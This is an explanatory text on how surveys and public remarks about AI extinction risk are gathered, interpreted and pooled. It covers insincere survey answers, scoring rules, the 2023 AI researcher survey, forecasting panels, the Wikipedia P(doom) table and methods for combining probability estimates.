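Researchers who ask experts directly can specify the event, time span and units in advance, which avoids most of the guesswork needed to interpret a podcast remark. But people joke on questionnaires too, and some choose answers to show support for their side. Survey researchers have measured how often each happens, mostly among teenagers and voters rather than experts.

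### Pranksters and bogus respondents

A reviewer once asked the educational psychologist Joseph Robinson-Cimpian how he could be sure that the teenagers who said they were gay on his survey really were. He answered in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (2014), which uses the term *mischievous responders* for young people who give extreme and possibly untruthful answers to several questions. To identify them, he counts rare answers that a prankster might enjoy giving and that should be unrelated to sexual orientation, such as being exceptionally tall or having two or more children.

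The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys* describes how a researcher looked for pranksters in a 2012 web survey of more than 11,800 students at 22 Wisconsin high schools. He counted how many of ten rare answers each student gave. Only about 2% of students gave three or more, but the share was 11.7% among those who said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning, compared with 1.5% among those who said they were heterosexual. In the full data, more than 25% of transgender students said they frequently considered suicide, compared with 1.2% of their peers. After he removed the students with three or more rare answers, the figure for transgender students fell below 1%.

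Some of the students Cimpian removed were probably telling the truth, since a teenager in real trouble may have several unusual things to report. When he and other researchers repeated the exercise on national data in 2018, the gaps in suicidal thoughts and bullying largely remained, while some of the gaps in drug use shrank.

Adults who take surveys for money cause a different problem. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources for the Pew Research Center. They called a respondent bogus if the person took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, gave several written answers that didn't fit the question, or approved of everything. In the four opt-in samples, where people sign themselves up, 4 to 7% of interviews were bogus, compared with 1%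 in the two panels that recruit people from a random sample of home addresses.

These respondents leaned towards approval, whereas random clicking would only add noise. Among those Kennedy and colleagues flagged, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare, and some wrote things like "Great product" regardless of the question. Removing them lowered the share of people who thought the country was heading in the right direction by two points in the opt-in panels and by four on a crowdsourcing site. The usual safeguards caught few of them. For example, 84% of the bogus respondents correctly chose "Silver" when a question told them to do so if they were paying attention.

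### How joke answers swamp a rare opinion

Insincere answers do little harm to estimates of common opinions when they make up only a few percent of the total. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey, 40 of them aren't serious, and 20 of those 40 pick the most outrageous option. If half of the 960 serious people sincerely hold that view, the survey records 480 + 20 = 500 supporters, or 50%, which is the correct share.

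Now suppose that only 1% of the serious people hold the view. That's about 10 people, so the survey records 30 supporters, 20 of whom are joking, and the estimate is three times too high. Anyone who studied those 30 supporters to learn what sort of person holds the view would mostly be studying jokers.

Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a December 2023 opt-in poll by *The Economist* and YouGov in which one in five young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was a myth. The result made international news. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* reports that when Pew asked the question again in a survey that recruited people at random, 3% of young Americans said the Holocaust was a myth.

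Bogus answers at Pew's average rate can't account for that gap. If the true figure is 3% and every bogus respondent agreed with the statement, about 17.5% of the young respondents must have been bogus to produce the 20% (0.175 + 0.825 × 0.03 = 0.20). The rate of bogus answers does seem to be much higher than average among people who claim to be young. When Pew asked an opt-in sample in 2022 whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes.

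Few people in most groups believe that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, so an open online poll of self-described AI experts could greatly overstate how common that belief is. Surveys sent to named researchers are safer because, as with Pew's address-based panels, nobody can join without an invitation.

### Asking people whether they were serious

Aust, Diedenhofen and colleagues (2012), in *Seriousness checks are useful to improve data validity in online research*, asked respondents directly whether they had taken part seriously. They recruited voters through Google ads in the week before the 2009 German federal election and had 3,490 usable responses. The question came on the last page, and people who had just clicked through to look at the survey could choose "I have just clicked through, please throw my data away." Only 112 people, or 3.2%, chose that option.

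Non-serious respondents gave less consistent answers. Of this group, 51.5% intended to vote for the same party as in the previous election, compared with 66.7% of serious respondents. The serious group's voting intentions were also closer to the election result, with errors for the five main parties adding up to 20.0 percentage points, compared with 29.5 for the rest. The second difference is weak evidence, because small samples tend to have larger errors. A random sample of 112 serious respondents would have been off by about 26 points on average.

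Even so, the check takes only one question, and it found people the other checks would have missed. Those who admitted to clicking through took about as long over the survey as everyone else and were no more likely to contradict themselves about their income. The main limitation, as Aust and colleagues point out, is that their participants were unpaid and had no reason to lie. Someone who fears losing a fee will probably claim to be serious. The question is more promising for an unpaid or named expert, and an interviewer could ask a version of it, such as "Is that a number you'd want me to quote?"

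### Expressive responding

Attentive people may also give answers they don't believe, to make a point. Researchers have three main ways to detect this *expressive responding*. They can pay people for correct answers, so that giving a partisan answer they don't believe can lose them money. They can also pay for "don't know", so that people who are unsure have no reason to give their party's answer instead. Or they can ask about something anyone can see.

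*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), by John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber, tested whether payments would narrow the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions, such as how unemployment changed under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another. Also paying a smaller amount for "don't know" than for a correct answer cut it by about 80%. On this evidence, much of the apparent disagreement about facts came from respondents cheering for their party or guessing.

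For *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018), Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks surveyed 1,388 Americans just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when his spokesman was insisting that the crowd had been the largest ever. They showed some respondents two unlabelled photographs, one of Trump's inauguration and one of Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which showed more people. Obama's crowd was plainly bigger, but 15% of Trump's voters chose the picture of Trump's crowd, an answer they could see was false. Only 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3% of people who hadn't voted chose it.

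Later studies have found less expressive responding than the payment experiments suggest. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), Adam Berinsky ran several experiments to discourage insincere answers among Republicans who said Obama was a Muslim and Democrats who said federal officials knew about the September 11 attacks in advance. Almost none of the answers changed. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair also found that most Republicans who said fraud decided the 2020 election seemed to believe it.

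Payment may explain part of the difference, because people who want the money will give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, whether or not they believe it. The difference in topics may also contribute. Few people have a firm opinion about past unemployment rates, so they may guess in their party's favor until someone pays them to think, whereas people who say an election was stolen have often thought about it a lot. An aggregator should therefore assume a survey answer is sincere unless there is specific evidence that it isn't, even when the answer is angry or seems absurd. Discarding such answers as posturing would mostly mean dismissing sincere ones.

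None of these tests works directly on forecasts about AI, since nobody yet knows the correct answers, but some answers can still look more like cheerleading than others.

### How to ask experts for probabilities

*Expert elicitation* is a more careful kind of survey that engineers and regulators use when they need numbers and have little data. The details vary, but a typical procedure goes like this.

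1. The organizers define each event so precisely that nobody could later argue about whether it happened.
2. They train the experts, usually with practice questions that have known answers, so that the experts discover how often their "90% sure" is wrong.
3. Each expert makes a first estimate in private.
4. The experts see one another's estimates, usually without names, and discuss the reasons for their differences.
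5. Each expert revises in private, and the organizers combine the results.

Private estimates protect against several of the motives that distort public remarks. An expert who writes down a number alone and anonymously has no audience to amuse and no reason to outdo a rival. Experts discuss their estimates only afterwards, so the first speaker can't pull everyone else towards their own figure, and the discussion reveals any misunderstanding of the question before the final round.

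Organizers who can check the answers later may also pay or rank the experts with a *scoring rule*. A rule is *proper* if people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The best known is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The forecaster pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, where q is the probability they reported. For a forecaster who really believes p, the expected penalty is

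p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q = p, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. Other rules that look just as reasonable don't reward honesty. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so that a forecast of 30% gets a penalty of 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. The table shows the expected penalties for someone who believes the chance is 10%.

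| Reported probability | Brier penalty | Plain distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% (honest) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.82 |

This person does best under the plain-distance rule by reporting 0%. The Brier score heavily penalizes reporting 90% as a provocation, but it hardly penalizes exaggerating very small probabilities. Someone who believes 0.1% and reports 1% raises their expected penalty by only 0.009², or about 0.00008, so even a scored forecaster has little reason to be careful about the difference. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is stricter about small probabilities, and its penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite.

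### When "50%" means "I don't know"

A sincere answer to a probability question may not be meant as a probability. In ordinary speech, "it's fifty-fifty" often means the speaker has no idea. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin investigated why so many people answer "50" when a survey asks for a probability. They found that 50s were more common when people had to fill in a blank than when they could mark a point on a printed scale. When a 1997 US survey asked teenagers how likely they were to die within the next year, a conspicuous group answered 50%, though the true figure is below 0.1%.

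Suppose that 80 of 100 experts believe some risk is 5%, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50%. The median is 5%, and the mean is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14%. In 2023, AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparable, within 100 years had nearly the same median (5%) and mean (14.4%). Their answers were more spread out than in this example, so undecided people can't be the whole explanation. But the example shows that a mean far above the median doesn't prove there is a pessimistic minority.

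Surveys can ask a follow-up question to find out whether an answer of 50% means even odds or "I don't know." The US Health and Retirement Study, which surveys older Americans, began asking some people who answered 50% whether they thought the outcomes were equally likely or were just unsure, and many said they were unsure. A summarizer usually can't ask, but it can avoid reporting an expert's "50%" as a finding of even odds when nothing else shows that the expert had worked it out.

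### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The AI survey that journalists quote most often comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. Each person answered one of three randomly assigned wordings of a question about extinction, and the paper's 2024 version gives the results for each.

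| Event (paraphrased) | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advances in AI cause human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Advances in AI cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than that of the broader event. The researchers nevertheless gave it a higher median and a higher mean. The 3.2-point difference between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is too large to blame on chance. The phrase about control probably brings a particular story to mind, which makes the outcome seem more likely. Wording affected dates even more. Researchers asked for the year when machines would have a 50% chance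 of beating humans at every task typically put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

As far as anyone can tell, these answers are sincere. 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely put at least 5% on something like extinction. Someone who only wanted to signal alarm or scorn would put all the probability on one side.

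Jokes couldn't have moved the median much either. Suppose 4% of the people who answered the 100-year question were joking and all wrote 100%. Removing them would lower the mean from 14.4% to 10.8%, but the median would stay at 5%. The new median would be the old 48th percentile, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that even the 45th percentile is 5%. That's a good reason to report medians when some answers may be insincere.

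Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so a more worrying possibility is that people who fear AI were more likely to respond. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. Of those who started, 95% finished, so few people quit when extinction came up. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was also 5%. This last result is the strongest evidence against the bias, because people are unlikely to volunteer out of concern about something they have hardly considered.

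The same check also shows that much of the 5% comes from people who have barely thought about the question and may have made up a number on the spot. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many skilled researchers had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power and resources. A sincere answer from someone in the other 79% can still carry little information about AI.

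Some critics suspect that people write "5%" to mean "very unlikely". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment with members of the public. Asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median person said 5%. Others had to answer in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. Grace replies that someone who really means 0.0001% would round it to 0 or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought more about AI's effects give similar or slightly higher numbers. Both points are reasonable, but careful prompting might still lower the researchers' figure by a factor of two or ten, and nobody seems to have tested this.

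A summary should also keep the survey's wording. "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" is wrong because the question included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace says some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments.

### The tournament and the newer panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came much closer to a full elicitation. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with specialists in AI, nuclear war and biology, a small group of experts on existential risk in general, and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Participants received background information, made their own forecasts, then spent months debating in teams and revising their forecasts.

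Grace and colleagues list the final median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters gave 0.38%, the AI experts 3% and the general risk experts 4.75%. The intervals around the expert figures are wide (0.49 to 10% for the AI experts) because the groups were small. Months of argument did little to narrow the differences between the groups.

Estimates varied enormously within each group. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest, which was about one in a trillion. No evidence could justify choosing one in a trillion over one in a million for an event like this, so the lower number is better read as an emphatic "no", much like hyperbole, even from a skilled forecaster with every incentive to be careful. It barely affects the median, but it can dominate the result under some methods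 of pooling estimates.

Careful procedure doesn't guarantee accuracy either. One of the tournament's questions was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of what experts and the public believe about AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its questions are much more exact than the usual interview question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, on the survey of April and May 2026, defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median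 expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, expected it by 2050.

LEAP also repeats questions to the same people. Nine months after first rating AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by importance, 264 experts and superforecasters rated it again. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. People who had been joking or answering at random would be unlikely to repeat themselves that closely, so repetition is some evidence of sincerity, as it is for public remarks.

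Precise questions are easy to misreport, even for the people who wrote them. LEAP asked experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, and the first report presented it as the probability of that scenario. But an expert who is certain that progress will be slow could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute reworded its report after critics objected.

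The most recent LEAP estimates of catastrophe appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which reports that experts saw a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. In the same paragraph, it attributes to Dario Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but he had spoken only of things going "really, really badly" and gave no date. The paper thus compares the survey result with a more specific claim than Amodei made.

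### What a better questionnaire can't fix

A scoring rule works only if someone survives to apply it. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is p and reports q. If humanity dies out, nobody collects the penalty, so the expected penalty is only (1 − p)q². That is smallest at q = 0, whatever p is, so a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for saying that extinction is impossible. Paying the pessimist in advance, as in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, avoids this problem for two people but is hard to do for a panel.

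In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Ezra Karger and colleagues suggested paying two separate groups of forecasters to predict each other's median. If each group expects the other to work hard and answer honestly, its best strategy is to do the same. The tournament used a version of this method, but it rewards people for predicting opinions rather than events, so the payments will reinforce any mistake both groups share.

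Self-selection is just as hard to correct. The typical answer to roughly the same question ranges from below 1% to about 50%, depending on which group a summarizer picks.

| Group | Event | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
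| 59 people at a meeting on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Close to the 2023 researchers' question | 40–60% |

The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes the gap mostly to who chose to attend, along with differences in wording, answer format and date. The audience picked from ranges, and since the typical person chose the one around 50%, some may also have meant "I don't know". People who choose a career in preventing catastrophe, or spend an evening hearing about it, already think it's fairly likely. Selection also removes skeptics. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who considers the risk negligible, has declined to give an exact number, and skeptics who think the question is meaningless will drop out of any survey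 that includes it.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys asked different questions of different samples, so the rise from 35% to over half doesn't measure a change in opinion, though opinion may well have shifted after three years of very fast progress.

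Finally, surveys like the one of AI researchers publish answers without names, so they can show what a typical researcher thinks but not what Sam Altman or Geoffrey Hinton thinks. To report an individual's views, a summarizer has to go back to what that person has said in public.

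## Turning remarks into probabilities and combining them

Wikipedia's editors turn well-known people's public remarks about AI risk into numbers. In early December 2026, their table of P(doom) estimates listed 39 people, from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9–99.999999%. The table cites its sources and footnotes some entries, so a reader can often trace a number back to the original remark.

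### From a remark to a table entry

The table puts Yann LeCun below 0.01% and adds in a footnote, "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The article it cites, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, gives both the figure and the comparison but doesn't quote LeCun on either. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, also includes the comparison in its *List of p(doom) values*. Somebody may have derived the figure from the comparison, but if so, the conversion was loose. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million, a hundred times lower than 0.01%.

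Other sources report LeCun's view differently. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun* records it as "~0%" with "high" confidence, though a language model probably wrote some of the text, since the site's data include a field called "llmSummary". A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* doubted that LeCun had ever claimed zero risk, and took him to mean that the problem looks manageable and that people can reconsider if that changes. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported him as saying that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is a much weaker claim than the one about the asteroid, because nuclear war is much more likely than a deadly asteroid. LeCun may have become less confident, or he may just have chosen a different comparison.

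Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the funder Open Philanthropy, appears at "10–90%". In 2022 he wrote about a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon, and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%. He was judging how confident other people should be, but the entry turns this into a range for his own estimate and leaves out both the scenario and the fact that he was talking about takeover.

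The table also gets some dates wrong. It dates Shane Legg's 5–50% to May 2025, when an editor looked up the source, but Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, gave the answer in 2011. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him as saying "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" about the period within a year of something like human-level AI, and reports that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The table dates Dario Amodei's 10–25% to a 2025 interview in which he said 25%. He gave the range in October 2023, and ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* quotes him as talking about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

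Each of the entries below loses something different when a tool copies only the number.

| What disappears | Entry | What the person said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The event | Paul Christiano, 50% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI; he put extinction at about 20% |
| The time span | Emad Mostaque, 50% | A coin toss, "given an undefined time period" |
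| The condition | Geoffrey Irving, 50% | Only if someone builds superintelligence |
| The tone | Grady Booch, about 0% | As likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him |
| The strength of the concern | Sam Altman, above 0% | "Big enough to take seriously" |

Older copies of the table contain worse mistakes, which editors have since fixed. PrivacyTools' *P(doom)*, a copy from June 2025, lists Altman's P(doom) as "&gt;50%". The entry cites a 2016 CNN article that quoted his line about AI most likely leading to the end of the world but left out the part about great companies. The table thus presented a literal misreading of a quip as data. The entry was gone by August 2025, and the current one is based on an interview he gave that October.

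The August copy, *P(doom)*, lists the computer scientist Richard Sutton at 0%. A footnote explains that he doesn't consider human extinction necessarily bad, so the 0% reflects a value judgment rather than an estimate of how likely extinction is. A copy from March 2026, *P(doom)*, lists Yoshua Bengio at 50%, but he had said about 20%. He based that estimate on several inputs, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity. The entry seems to give one of his inputs as his final estimate.

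The March copy also lists Roko Mijic, known for a thought experiment about a vengeful AI, at −60% to −50%. He had posted that his P(doom) was "negative 50%". A probability can't be negative, so this can't be a literal estimate. He probably meant that AI makes a catastrophe less likely overall, which is a sincere and common opinion, expressed as a joke. A tool could report that opinion in words but couldn't enter it in a column of percentages.

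### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton has two entries, ">50%" for his independent impression and "10–20%" for his view all things considered. In 2024 he told METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that he thought the risk was above 50% but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He arrived at 10–20% by taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

Hinton means both numbers sincerely, but they have different uses. Someone who wants his best guess should use the adjusted figure. Someone who plans to average him with other experts should use his own impression, because the average will already include their opinions. Suppose Hinton's own impression is 50% and nine colleagues think 5%. The average is (9 × 5 + 50) / 10 = 9.5%. If he has already moved to 15% out of respect for those colleagues, the average is 6%, which counts their opinions twice.

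Elon Musk's entry in the table has a similar problem, because it adds hardly any evidence to Hinton's. According to TechRadar, Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was "about 10% or 20% or something like that". TechSpot reports that Hinton has since said he was in "the unfortunate position" of agreeing with Musk on 10 to 20%, and that he called the figure "just a wild guess".

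Hinton's figure has also stayed roughly the same while the event and the deadline changed. TechRadar reports it as a 10% chance that AI wipes us out within 20 years, and TechSpot as a 10 to 20% chance that AI takes over. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives 10 to 20% for extinction within three decades. In September 2026, a BBC interviewer raised a claim about the next ten years, and Hinton said 10% seemed a reasonable estimate, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He also said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thought it might come in ten or less.

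To compare forecasts over different periods, a tool can assume that the risk is the same every year. A probability p over t years then becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t) over T years, so a 10% risk over ten years is 19% over 20 years and 27% over 30. By that arithmetic, Hinton's answers describe very different levels of danger. The assumption fits AI poorly, since few people think the risk in 2027 is the same as in 2047, but the calculation shows how much the period matters.

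The simplest explanation is that Hinton isn't calculating anything. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that the number had no basis in science or research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton replied in the *Guardian* that he wasn't predicting anything and just wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over, and the number is meant to show that the risk is of that kind. So his 10% is a sincere statement about seriousness, and "Hinton thinks the risk is large enough that nobody should ignore it" is closer to what he means than any figure with a deadline.

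### Numbers behind words

Many speakers give no number at all, so a tool has to decide what probability "likely" or "a real possibility" stands for, and people can read such phrases very differently. In 1951 the office of Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, told the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states was "a serious possibility". As Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

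Some institutions define such words, but their definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for anything from 66% up, while US intelligence agencies use it for 55 to 80%. Definitions also don't help ordinary readers much. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked volunteers to interpret sentences from IPCC reports for *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). The volunteers took the extreme terms to be much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult its definitions. Their interpretations were closer to the IPCC's meaning when the sentence gave the numbers next to the word.

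People also attach a higher number to the same phrase when the event is more common, as Thomas Wallsten, Samuel Fillenbaum and James Cox showed in 1986. "There's a good chance of rain" suggests a higher probability in a wet month than in a dry one. A reader who thinks an AI catastrophe is absurd will therefore tend to attach a lower number to "a good chance of disaster" than the speaker intended.

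A summarizer that has to convert words into probabilities should use a range, such as 55 to 90% for "likely", and keep the original word next to it so that readers can disagree with the conversion. A conversion table won't help if the word was part of a joke. Taking "probably" to mean more than 50% is reasonable, but that is how Altman's quip ended up in a table at "&gt;50%".

### Extracting stances and forecasts from text

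Researchers in *opinion mining*, the automatic analysis of opinions in text, mostly avoid numbers. A common task is *stance detection*, in which a program decides whether a text is for a proposition, against it, or neither. In 2016 Saif Mohammad and colleagues ran a public competition on this for the SemEval workshop, using nearly 5,000 tweets on topics such as abortion, atheism and Hillary Clinton. The best of the 19 teams scored 67.8 out of 100 (an average of the F1 scores for "favor" and "against"), slightly below the 69.0 that the organizers got from a simple program that looked at short sequences of words. Language models have since made the task much easier, but the three labels still suit remarks like Booch's, which make it obvious which side he is on but not what probability he assigns to doom.

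Work on *event factuality* comes closer to extracting forecasts. For *FactBank* (2009), Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky labeled more than 9,000 events in news articles by whether a given source presented each one as certain, probable or possible, and as happening or not happening. A summary of expert opinion also needs to tie each label to its source, since a minister may be certain of something that a critic in the same article thinks merely possible. But readers often disagreed about the label when Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts had ten people judge each of several hundred of these sentences for *Did It Happen?* (2012), partly because they drew on what they knew about the world. *Did It Happen?* recommended recording the spread of readings.

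For *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011), students at Hamilton College manually collected 472 predictions by 26 American columnists and television guests and rated each on a five-point scale from "will not happen" to "will absolutely happen". Most punditry is too imprecise to support a much finer scale.

A tool could combine these methods by filling in a form for each remark, with fields for the event, deadline, condition, probability, whose opinion it is, the exact words and a link to the recording. The hard part is leaving a field empty when the remark doesn't supply that information. For example, Karnofsky's remark has a condition and an event but no probability of his own, so an extractor that must always return a number will make one up.

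### Four rules for pooling

Once a tool has some numbers, it can pool them in several ways.

- The *mean* adds up the probabilities and divides by how many there are.
- The *median* is the middle one when they are in order, or halfway between the two middle ones.
- The *trimmed mean* drops the same number of estimates from the top and the bottom and averages the rest.
- The *geometric mean of odds* turns each probability into odds, multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability.

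In symbols, the last rule is o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), and the pooled probability is o / (1 + o). For two experts at 5% and 50%, the odds are 0.053 and 1, the square root of their product is 0.229, and the pooled probability is 18.7%. The mean of the two probabilities is 27.5%.

Statisticians have good reasons to like the geometric mean of odds. Evidence multiplies odds, and if both experts learn something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds also double, from 0.229 to 0.459. The mean of their probabilities lacks this property, but it is additive. If experts give separate probabilities for extinction and for permanent loss of control without extinction, the two means add up to the mean for either happening, which generally isn't true of the geometric means.

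In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a version of the geometric rule that also pushes the result away from 50%. It beat several common alternatives on 69 geopolitical questions forecast by more than 1,300 people. But those forecasters had committed to their numbers and knew the numbers would be checked.

When estimates are close together, the rule for combining them hardly matters. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) asked four of its members for the chance of a disaster of a kind not on its list of risks, and got 30, 20, 20 and 15%. It reported 21%, the geometric mean of the probabilities. The mean and the geometric mean of odds also come to 21%, and the median is 20%. The results differ more when one number is extreme, as joking estimates tend to be.

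### Nine estimates and a quip

Suppose nine experts each put a risk at 5%, and a tenth makes a joke that the tool takes literally. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest numbers.

| The quip | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 14.4% | 5% | 5% | 10.1% |
| 99.999999% | 14.5% | 5% | 5% | 30.8% |
| 0.01% | 4.5% | 5% | 5% | 2.7% |
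| 0% | 4.5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| −50% | −0.5% | 5% | 5% | undefined |

A quip with a very high number can raise the mean a lot, but one near zero can lower it by half a point at most. The mean also barely changes if a quip goes from 99% to 99.999999%, whereas the geometric mean of odds rises from 10.1% to 30.8%. The six extra nines raise the quip's odds from 99 to 1 to about 100 million to 1. Low quips can also pull the geometric mean down. If the tool used Ord's one in a million for LeCun's asteroid remark instead of 0.01%, the pooled estimate would fall from 2.7% to 1.7%.

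An estimate of 0% breaks the rule. Its odds are zero, which makes the product zero, so the other nine considered opinions have no effect. An estimate of 100% has infinite odds and forces the result to 100%, and one of each leaves the result undefined. Taking the physics in Booch's remark literally would not help. An ordinary room holds more than 10²⁶ oxygen molecules, and the chance that they all drift into one corner has about that many zeros after the decimal point. Even if a tool pooled that number with an estimate of 5% from everyone else on Earth, the result would still have over ten quadrillion zeros after the decimal point.

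The usual fix is to *clip* the numbers, replacing anything below some floor with the floor. But the pooled estimate then depends heavily on the choice of floor. For the nine experts and the zero, a floor of 0.1% gives a pooled estimate of 3.4%, while a floor of one in a million gives 1.7%.

The median looks perfect in this table partly because the nine experts agree. If their estimates were instead 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50%, the median would be 5%, and adding a joking answer of 99% would move it to 7.5%. The mean would move much more, from 14% to 22.5%. The median stays within the range of the sincere answers until insincere answers make up about half of the total.

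### Weighting by sincerity, and what trimming costs

A tool that has estimated how likely a remark is to be sincere can use that as its weight. In the worked example with an unknown researcher, the listener ended up 27% sure that "99%" was literal. The weighted mean is then

(9 × 5 + 0.27 × 99) / (9 + 0.27) = 7.7%.

If the speaker is the long-standing pessimist, with a weight of 83%, the pooled probability is about 13%. With the skeptical listener's 6.5%, it is 5.7%. All the uncertainty about the listener's prior therefore carries over into the pooled probability.

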